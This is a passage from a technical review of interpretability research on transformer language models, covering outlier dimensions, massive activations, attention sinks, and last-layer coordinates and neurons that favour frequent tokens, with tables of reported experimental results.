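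This would help reconcile the explanations based on position and frequency. The marker that opens every BERT input is extremely frequent and always comes first, and full stops are also frequent. Timkey and van Schijndel saw the dominant coordinates take distinctive values on these same tokens. Correlations in ordinary text cannot easily separate a token's frequency from its position or special role.

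To test whether frequency was a cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on different versions of the text. The first version had a separator after every sentence. The second had one only every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third had a separator after every sentence, but random rare words replaced many occurrences of common ones. The table shows each model's accuracy on MNLI.

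| Training text | Intact | Most damaging outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common words partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common words nearly eliminated the effect, which fits the frequency account. But it also corrupted the text and produced a weaker model, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the result. Their conclusion that the separator's frequency contributes to the outliers is harder to accept. Making the separator rarer reduced the number of damaging outliers from two to one, but it more than doubled the harm from disabling the worst one, from 12.7 to 31.8 points.

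Outside language, the same team found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, both with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, and took this as support for the frequency account. But they did find a pair in a vision transformer, where disabling both reduced accuracy on a 100-category image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. An image model has no common and rare words, so a skewed vocabulary cannot be the only cause. Later experiments on training without large outliers suggest that the optimizer, which updates the model's weights, is another factor. The earlier studies held it fixed.

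## Massive activations on the first token

The BERT experiments left open whether a model needs the information in its outlier coordinates or only their size. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on newer models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found entries of the hidden state up to about 100,000 times as large as the others, which they called massive activations. Setting four of these entries to zero ruined a model with seven billion parameters, but setting the same entries to their average changed almost nothing. Several teams have since worked out how a model produces these values, although they disagree about some of the steps and about what the values are for.

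### A few huge, nearly constant values

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an entry as a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of a short sentence contain about 40,000 entries at each layer, and at most four qualify. These are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In one example, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. In LLaMA2-70B, some exceeded 15,000.

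The coordinates are fixed for each model, but the affected tokens differ between models. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only on the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". The values appear suddenly in an early layer and stay nearly constant until near the final layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32.

The team edited the hidden state once, at the layer where the values first appear, then ran the rest of the model normally. For mean replacement, they used each entry's average over 100 texts.

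| Edit | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text. Accuracy is the mean of five tests, mostly with two or four answer options, on which guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized entries did no harm. These models therefore depend on the massive activations being present, but depend very little on how they vary from text to text. The variation is also small. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

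In both LLaMA2 models, none of the massive activations was in an outlier dimension, unlike in Qwen3-235B.

Tokens with massive activations are also attention sinks, like the special markers in BERT. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported in 2023 that newer language models attend heavily to the first token even when it means little. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks throughout the text-generating models they examined in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025). A common measure counts a token as a sink for an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) if it receives more than 30% of that head's attention on average. The sink rate is the share of heads with a sink.

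### Why the first token

In a text-generating model, no token can attend to later ones, so the first token gives all its attention to itself. Its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own normalized vector, while every later token can receive a mixture from itself and earlier tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested every vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of entries developed massive activations. Most of those that did not were characters from rare scripts, whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Entries rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

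Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the cause by forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sink rate at that position rose from 0.001 to 0.74, and massive activations appeared there too. The same happened in four other models, though only weakly in Mistral-7B, where the rate rose from 0.04 to 0.15. Changing the first token's position signal made little difference, which suggests that its position number is not the cause.

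Kiya and colleagues also fed the models a single token repeated 64 times. Each position then mixes identical vectors, which has the same result as no mixing. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position, even though attention was spread out. When the team inserted a different token, the massive activations subsided after it. This makes the absence of mixing a better explanation than self-attention itself. However, the effect was weaker and less consistent in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

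The start marker attracts attention even outside the first position. When the team moved it to the 16th position in Llama-2-7B, the sink rate there reached 0.76, while the ordinary token now in first position still had a rate of 0.92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that several heads in the early layers make full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves, which recreates the conditions of the first position.

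### How a feed-forward block writes the spike

The large values come mainly from a feed-forward block near the start of the network. In a SwiGLU block, each neuron j has two vectors of input weights, gⱼ and uⱼ. Its activation on a normalized input x is

aⱼ = SiLU(gⱼ·x) · (uⱼ·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. So when gⱼ·x is large and positive, the activation is close to (gⱼ·x)(uⱼ·x), which quadruples when x doubles.

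Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output of this block in LLaMA2-7B, at a coordinate k that holds massive activations, is approximately

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)²

where λₖ is a constant of very large size and s is a direction that all these coordinates nearly share. Normalized inputs have roughly equal lengths, so a token whose input has a cosine of 0.9 with s gets 81 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1. The shared direction explains why the coordinates spike together and in fixed proportions, which the constants λₖ determine. In the first position, attention applies the same linear map to every word, and this map turns the vector toward s.

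The derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged across the whole block. Mao, Chen and colleagues checked this in six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). They found it approximately true only in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the similarity was 0.23.

Mao and colleagues trace the spike to a single coordinate of the block's input, which they call the gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. It was 8.8 on the first token of one example, while every other coordinate was below 2 in size. If coordinate i has a large positive value x, the output approaches

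output ≈ x² Σⱼ gⱼᵢ uⱼᵢ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the output column of neuron j, and the sum covers only neurons with a positive gⱼᵢ. For coordinate 894, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared contributions, and its output column is large in just the coordinates that spike. Random input vectors also produced massive activations when their largest entry was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. In each of the other five models, the team found a similar input coordinate and two or three dominant neurons.

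The failed assumption affects one step of the earlier derivation, which Mao and colleagues corrected without overturning its main idea. SiLU can change the vector as a whole by setting thousands of negative inputs to nearly zero, and still pass on the one large positive input that produces the spike. Both derivations give quadratic growth, and the gating channel is roughly the case in which s points along a single coordinate.

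Researchers also disagree somewhat about where the spike forms. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* places it in one layer per model, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, removing that layer's feed-forward block made the large values fade in deeper layers, and removing the normalization before the block made them smaller. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two contributing blocks in Qwen2.5-7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives layer 6, while Mao and colleagues found the spike in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The teams used different criteria for emergence, which may explain the difference.

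### From spike to attention sink

The spike persists because later layers typically contribute values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Its effect on the normalized input to each block is very different.

If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, its mean square is (1,000² + 4,095) / 4,096, or about 245, and its root mean square is about 15.7. Before applying the learned weights γ, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by 15.7, which gives about 64 for the large coordinate and 0.06 for the others. No coordinate can exceed √4,096, or 64, after this division, so raising the large coordinate from 1,000 to 10,000 barely changes its normalized value but shrinks the others to about 0.006.

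Normalization thus removes most of what distinguishes one first token from another. Suppose two such vectors share a spike of 1,000, and their other coordinates are 1 or −1 at random. The spike raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.996. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, different tokens with massive activations had cosine similarities close to 1 after the spike formed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports the same result for Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, on inputs ranging from mathematics problems to open-ended text.

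An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. It computes each key by applying a linear map to that token's normalized hidden state. Since the first token's normalized hidden state has only a few sizeable entries, its key is nearly the same for every text, and a head can learn queries that match it. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so if the first token scores 6 points higher than each of 99 other tokens, it gets 80% of the attention.

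The usual explanation for why this is useful is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can attend to a token that contributes little. Each token's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, which is another linear function of the token's normalized hidden state. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the sink's value vectors as close to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sinks in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to every token in a text, which makes them equivalent to a constant bias term.

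Two interventions test whether the spike causes the sink in a trained model. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the spike from forming in Llama-3-8B, the sink rate fell to 0 from between 0.85 and 1. Mao and colleagues changed coordinate 894 on the first token of LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the block that writes the spike. The first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer when the coordinate had its normal value of about 8.8, and 46% when it was set to −7.5 or below.

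The intermediate settings are harder to reconcile with the claim that this one coordinate controls the spike. The first token still received about 89% of the attention at every setting down to −2.5, including 0, where the x² term vanishes. Either other coordinates can also trigger the spike, or a much smaller spike is enough for a full sink. The second explanation is plausible because a spike of 300 in the example above would still be 63 after RMSNorm.

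Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by writing values of about the same size and the opposite sign into the spike coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 does this. In Qwen3-4B, the cancellation does not last, and massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers.

### Models with sinks but no spike

An experiment on a trained model shows what that model relies on, but a model trained differently might not need it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows some of the results.

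| Training setup | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with RMSNorm before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Additional RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
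| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The team concluded that sinks do not require massive activations. The row with an additional RMSNorm is weak evidence for this by itself, because in the example with 4,096 coordinates, a spike of 520 still comes out of RMSNorm at 63.5 and so could have the same effect as one of 3,818. DynamicTanh provides a better test because it applies a bounded S-shaped function to each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others. The model with DynamicTanh had sinks in 61% of its heads, more than the standard model, and predicted text equally well.

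Spikes can also grow without more sinks. Without weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, the largest activation tripled while sinks became rarer. The model trained only on predictions late in long texts had the largest spikes in the table and few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words. However, they measured sinks on 64-token inputs, and this model had never been trained to predict at such early positions, so it could behave differently on long texts.

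The gate multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current hidden state, so a head can shrink its output to near zero without a sink. With the gate, both sinks and spikes nearly disappeared. In a pilot in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), however, a gate roughly halved the largest values, from 74.9 to 36.2, but barely changed the attention going to the sink.

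Sun, Chen and colleagues had tried a related change in 2024, giving each attention head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belong to no token, so that the head could put unneeded attention there. The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. Adding a learned sink token at the start of the text did not prevent massive activations. A built-in sink may be less effective in much larger models. DeepSeek-V4 has one, but its first token can still receive substantial attention, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026).

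These results are compatible with the ablations. Llama-3-8B learned to build its sinks from a spike, so removing the spike destroys them, but a model that cannot use a spike during training learns another way to make sinks. BERT behaved similarly when researchers disabled its outliers before fine-tuning rather than after.

### Why training might favour a spike

If sinks can exist without massive activations, standard training must produce both for some other reason. Attention mixes tokens' vectors, which can make them all alike after many layers. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a theoretical paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes that sinks and massive activations limit this in different ways. In this account, sinks reduce mixing among the ordinary tokens, because a head that attends to the sink takes little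 from other tokens. Massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

The RMSNorm example suggests how the second part could work. If most heads attend to the first token, the contents of its value vector go to every later token. A spike makes that vector nearly independent of the word, which keeps the word's meaning from reaching the rest of the text. The paper's intervention fits this reading. With massive activations entirely suppressed, sinks came back after the sink token's value vector was removed, which left it no content to pass on.

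Another proposal is that training may enlarge the spike because it dampens excessive gradients, the signals that determine how training changes the weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes the argument. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. RMSNorm divides gradients by roughly the same denominator as the values, so in the example above, a spike of 1,000 reduces them about 16-fold. When researchers tested this idea by weakening the gradients that flow back through the value vectors, massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

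The experiments behind the two proposals both suggest that sinks and spikes usually occur together because of the value vectors. They do not show which proposal is right, and both could be, since the same vectors carry content forward and gradients back. In two Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the spike and the sinks appear together early in training, at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

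### A masking method that leaves the spike alone

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* treats the first token's fixed direction as a limitation because it makes attention less responsive to the input. The paper proposes a remedy called WeMask. In the layers after the spike forms, it zeroes the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm weights γ in the first token's input to attention. WeMask can be applied to a trained model or used during fine-tuning.

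The benefits are small. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of the coordinates raised the average over five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking without further training lowered all five scores slightly. Qwen gained more on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Masking half of the coordinates raised its score on that test from 66.2 to 73.8.

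Masking the largest entries of the first token's vector reduced accuracy on PIQA from 80.3% to 49.2%. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so this is no better than guessing. Masking random coordinates reduced accuracy to 56.0%. Yet when the researchers used WeMask to remove 70% of the coordinates, the average across five benchmarks was still 64.6%. It fell to 37.9% only when they removed all of them.

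A likely reason is that WeMask rarely removes the spike coordinates. Qiu and colleagues found that the weight γ for a coordinate with very large values is often tiny, and WeMask removes coordinates with large weights first. If so, attention can do without most of the first token's vector as long as the few spike coordinates remain, as expected from the RMSNorm arithmetic. A random mask sometimes removes those coordinates, and a mask based on size always does. Even the full mask did limited harm when it was in place during fine-tuning. The average was 62.2%, so the model had largely adapted to losing the first token's contribution.

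### What the values encode and what they hide

Massive activations encode a constant. On the first token, they cannot carry information about the rest of the sentence, because that token's hidden state does not depend on later tokens. They also carry little information about the first word itself, since nearly every word produces the same pattern. On full stops and line breaks, earlier text could in theory affect them, but the mean-replacement test in LLaMA2-7B shows that the model makes almost no use of their exact size. Their presence does show, trivially, that the token is a delimiter or comes first.

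A constant can still mask the content of other vectors. Besides dominating the principal components, as in the calculations in the opening section, it can distort a sentence vector made by averaging over all tokens. Suppose a sentence has n tokens with 4,096 coordinates each. The first token has a spike of 1,000 in one coordinate, and all other entries are 1 or −1 at random. In the average, the spike is 1,000/n and the rest has a squared length of about 4,095/n. Two unrelated sentences of n tokens then have a cosine of about

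1,000² / (1,000² + 4,095 n)

The similarity is 0.92 for sentences of 20 tokens and 0.55 for sentences of 200, although the sentences have nothing in common. Similarity scores would therefore partly reflect length. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, they would also depend on whether the text contains a full stop or a line break, because either one adds a second token with a massive activation.

The content is still in the other tokens' vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that performance on tasks that use hidden states as embeddings peaks in the middle layers, where the first token dominates the variance. Leaving the affected tokens out of the average avoids the distortion and is a simple form of readout removal, but it requires knowing which tokens those are. Skipping the first token should be enough for LLaMA2-13B, but not for Mixtral. It may also not be enough for newer models that combine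 standard attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token with the largest value changes more often from one layer to the next in these models.

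## Last-layer coordinates that favour frequent words

The ten most frequent tokens make up 23% to 25% of English Wikipedia, depending on the model's vocabulary (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). A model can therefore score fairly well by favouring common tokens whenever the context does not suggest something better. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues traced much of this tendency to between 12 and 38 coordinates of the last layer in five of the eight models they studied (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025). These coordinates act directly on the scores of common words, whereas massive activations affect the output indirectly, through attention.

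### Which coordinates qualify

The team gave each model the first 100 words of each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and had it predict the first token of the next word. They recorded the last-layer hidden state used for each prediction. Their formula for the logits multiplies this hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, so it is the hidden state after the final normalization.

To find outliers, they pooled the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages and called the top 1% extreme. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if its median value is extreme, so it is extreme in at least half of the passages. In a model with 5,120 coordinates, this rule allows at most 102 outlier dimensions. If all coordinates had similar values, the extreme values would be scattered among them and none would qualify.

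Each of the eight models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, whose average size was at least eight standard deviations above the mean. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, and no massive activations were found in the last layer.

### Removing the outliers, and removing everything else

The team then set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model's top guess was right. They repeated the test with every coordinate except the outliers set to zero. The table shows the accuracy and the number of different tokens each model predicted over the 50,000 passages.

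| Model | Outliers | Accuracy: intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept | Different tokens: intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
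| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

As a control, the team zeroed the same number of random coordinates, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. When they kept only random coordinates, accuracy was always below 0.1%.

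With only its outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 passages and "a" for 5,015. Llama-3-8B predicted "in", "and", a comma or an opening bracket about 80% of the time. Such predictions are poor but not useless, since "the" and "a" alone are the right answer in 7.5% of the passages. The predictions don't always follow word frequency closely. Mistral-7B, for example, predicted "two" and "large" more than 1,000 times each.

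Zeroing the outliers instead made the first five models predict a wider range of tokens. The team also plotted how often each token was the top guess against how often it occurs in the corpus, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean the guesses were proportional to frequency. In Pythia-12B, removing the outliers lowered the slope from 1.35 to 0.74, so the model went from guessing common tokens disproportionately often to guessing them disproportionately rarely. A slope above 1 in an intact model is not necessarily an error. If "the" has a probability of 30% in many contexts and no other token is more likely, the top guess is "the" in all of them.

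Zeroing random coordinates is an imperfect control because typical coordinates are far smaller than the outliers, so it removes much less of the vector. However, no normalization follows this edit, so the lost accuracy must come from what the outliers add to the logits, not from the rescaling that may have caused some of the damage in BERT and RoBERTa.

Puccetti and colleagues had found the reverse in BERT, which predicted common tokens too often once they disabled its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of an outlier could explain this. Another likely reason is where the edit was made. Disabling coordinates in every layer of BERT damages its use of context, but the output stage still favours common words, as described below, so the model falls back on them.

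### How a steady coordinate gives common words a head start

If c is the final vector and u_t is token t's row of the unembedding matrix, the token's logit is

logit_t = Σᵢ cᵢ u_tᵢ

A token's logit is a sum over coordinates, so it splits exactly into a part from the outliers and a part from all the others. If coordinate i has nearly the same large value cᵢ in every context, it adds nearly the same amount to a given token's logit. That amount is high for tokens with a large weight u_tᵢ of the same sign as cᵢ. If common tokens have larger weights of that sign, the coordinate raises their logits more than those of rare tokens in every context.

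Here is a made-up example with three words and three coordinates. The unembedding weights are (0.5, 0, 0) for "the", (0.1, 1, 0) for "river" and (0, 0, 1) for "heron". The first coordinate is always 10, and the other two depend on the context.

| Made-up case | Hidden state | Logits: the, river, heron | Probabilities: the, river, heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague context | (10, 2, 1) | 5, 3, 1 | 87%, 12%, 2% |
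| Vague context, first coordinate zeroed | (0, 2, 1) | 0, 2, 1 | 9%, 67%, 24% |
| Context about a wading bird | (10, 1, 8) | 5, 2, 8 | 5%, 0.2%, 95% |
| Same context, first coordinate zeroed | (0, 1, 8) | 0, 1, 8 | 0.03%, 0.1%, 99.9% |
| Only the first coordinate kept | (10, 0, 0) | 5, 1, 0 | 98%, 2%, 1% |

The first coordinate gives "the" 5 points more than "heron", which multiplies its odds against "heron" by e⁵, or about 148. "Heron" still scores higher if the other coordinates favour it by more than 5 points, as they do in the context about a wading bird. Zeroing the first coordinate leaves the prediction in that context unchanged but changes the prediction in the vague context from "the" to "river". Keeping only the first coordinate always yields "the".

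The actual values in Pythia-12B look similar. When the model predicts one of the tokens its outlier coordinates favour, the 36 outliers add about 5 to that token's logit, and the other 5,084 coordinates together add about as much.

A model could predict a rarer word than "the" in two ways. The outliers could change sign and lower the logit of "the" when it does not fit, or they could keep raising it while the other coordinates outweigh them. To find out which happens, the team looked at tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without its outliers, such as "States". In contexts where Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other coordinates add even more to the logit of "States". The other coordinates decide these cases partly because the team chose tokens whose prediction depends little on the outliers. But that selection does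 not require the outliers to keep adding the same amount to the logit of "the", so the result is good evidence that this amount is constant.

In OLMo-2-13B, the outliers lower the logits of both common and rarer tokens, but they lower those of common tokens less. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the outliers still make common tokens more likely relative to rarer ones.

In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the tokens they favour sum to about zero, which explains why zeroing them has little effect. StableLM-2-12B is harder to explain, because zeroing its outliers lowers accuracy by 19 points but makes the model predict fewer different tokens and favour common ones more. Its outliers apparently improve accuracy in some way other than by boosting frequent words.

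### Which weights make the values large

Since the outliers are large in most contexts, Macocco and colleagues looked for fixed weights that could cause this. They first computed the hidden-state directions that the output matrix of the last feed-forward block amplifies most. In each direction, they marked the coordinates more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Pythia-12B, 4 of the 7 marked coordinates in the first direction were outlier dimensions, as were 25 of the 43 in the second. Only 36 of the model's 5,120 coordinates are outliers, so we would expect less than one match by chance in either case.

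The final normalization has the same pattern. In Pythia-12B, 16 of the 52 coordinates with unusual scaling weights γ were outliers, as were 20 of the 39 with unusual offsets β. Results were similar in most of the other models. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, only the feed-forward matrix seems to contribute, and in StableLM-2-12B the effect is clearest in γ. These results are only overlaps between lists of coordinates, since the team did not change the weights to see whether the outliers would shrink.

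The large γ values contrast with the tiny ones that Qiu and colleagues found for outliers inside the network. Qiu's 2026 talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* describes outliers as rescaling the other coordinates. If the last-layer outliers did only this, zeroing them after normalization should have little effect. That was the case in OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, but in the six models that lost accuracy, the last-layer outliers must affect the output directly, whether or not they also rescale the other coordinates.

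The offset β had already turned up in earlier research on word frequency. In a model with LayerNorm, the logit of token t is

logit_t = u_t · (γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ) + u_t · β

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. As *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out, the second term does not depend on the input. It is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token.

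Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this bonus follows word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in GPT-2 Small. When they deleted β from the output stage, the model's average predictions moved further from the word frequencies of its training text. The KL divergence between the two rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small and from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base. The effect was much weaker in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17.

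Halving β in GPT-2 Large made its generated text slightly more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9. Deleting β from GPT-2 Small raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that making rare words more likely harms larger models less because they predict those words more accurately.

Llama, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Qwen use RMSNorm, which has no β. A coordinate that always has about the same value can have the same effect, because its product with the unembedding weights also adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. The lack of β may be one reason such coordinates arise, but it cannot be the only one, because Pythia-12B has a β and still developed 36 outliers.

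### When the coordinates appear in training

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so Macocco and colleagues could follow the outliers over time.

| Training step | Outliers | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
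| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 (end) | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, Pythia-12B overpredicted words such as "the", "that" and "of", although it had only one outlier and zeroing it made no difference. Some other mechanism therefore produced the preference for common words at first, and the outliers became partly responsible for it later. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) suggests that other models go through similar early stages. Word frequency, the probability of short word sequences and similarity of meaning accounted for much of the models' behaviour throughout training, and the pattern was consistent across three architectures.

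The set of outliers also keeps changing. Only 11 of the 38 at step 4,000 are still outliers at the end of training. Pythia comes to depend more on each outlier. Zeroing them lowers accuracy by 0.4 points at step 4,000 and by 5.4 points at step 64,000, even though their number falls by almost half between those steps.

### Final-layer neurons that adjust confidence

A year earlier, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had studied neurons in the last feed-forward block. Some of these, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues had named entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights but hardly change the logits relative to one another. This was odd because training normally penalizes large weights.

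In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix maps about 12 of the 768 directions in hidden-state space to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. This makes the hidden state longer, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number, and the context-dependent parts of all logits shrink in proportion. If the logits in the made-up vague context shrink from 5, 3 and 1 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, "the" remains the most likely word, but its probability drops from 87% to 67%, so the distribution is flatter and its entropy is higher.

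To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the LayerNorm denominator held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the denominator fixed removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B.

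In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the LayerNorm denominator with a constant throughout GPT-2 while fine-tuning it. The entropy neurons became inactive, as the explanation predicts. The modified GPT-2 XL had a loss only about 0.03 higher than a normally fine-tuned one, so GPT-2 can learn to predict almost as well without this mechanism.

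Entropy neurons seem to work as a hedge against confident mistakes. One of them in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of the next token. Holding the neuron at its average from before the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, so they cannot explain why the two differ in confidence.

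"Effective null space", Stolfo and colleagues' name for the nearly ignored directions, may be too strong. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studied the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the hidden state's component in these directions with its average and held the normalization scale fixed. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much as the random changes did.

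The reason is that most of the vocabulary hardly matters for any one prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", the choice may be between "cup" and "glass". A small change in the difference between those two logits can reverse the prediction, while large changes to the logits of implausible words can leave it unchanged. Xu found that the leading candidates differ strongly along the least amplified directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole does not. Xu did not test individual neurons, so the LayerNorm explanation still holds for the cases Stolfo and colleagues measured. But a small effect on the logits doesn't show that a direction has no direct effect on the output.

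Stolfo and colleagues discovered *token-frequency neurons*, which are closer to the last-layer outliers. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. To identify them, the team fixed one neuron at its average and restored the logits' original component along the pattern of log frequencies. If the restoration undid much of the effect of fixing the neuron, the neuron was acting through token frequency. The team found such neurons in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small.

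One neuron in Pythia-410M brings the model's predictions closer to the corpus frequencies by suppressing common tokens as it becomes more active. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. A neuron like this could adjust how much the outlier dimensions favour common tokens. The link is plausible because the last feed-forward block writes strongly into the outlier coordinates, but Macocco and colleagues leave it to future research.

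Predicting rare words also seems to depend more on specialized neurons. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) fixed final-layer neurons of GPT-2 and Pythia models at their average activation, one at a time. About 1% of the neurons had an exceptionally large effect on the loss for rare tokens, but there was no such group for common tokens. This would make sense if the models favour common words by default and other components have to counteract that. The evidence is indirect, though, because the measure counts any change in loss, including improvements.

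### Is a prior over words "non-semantic"?

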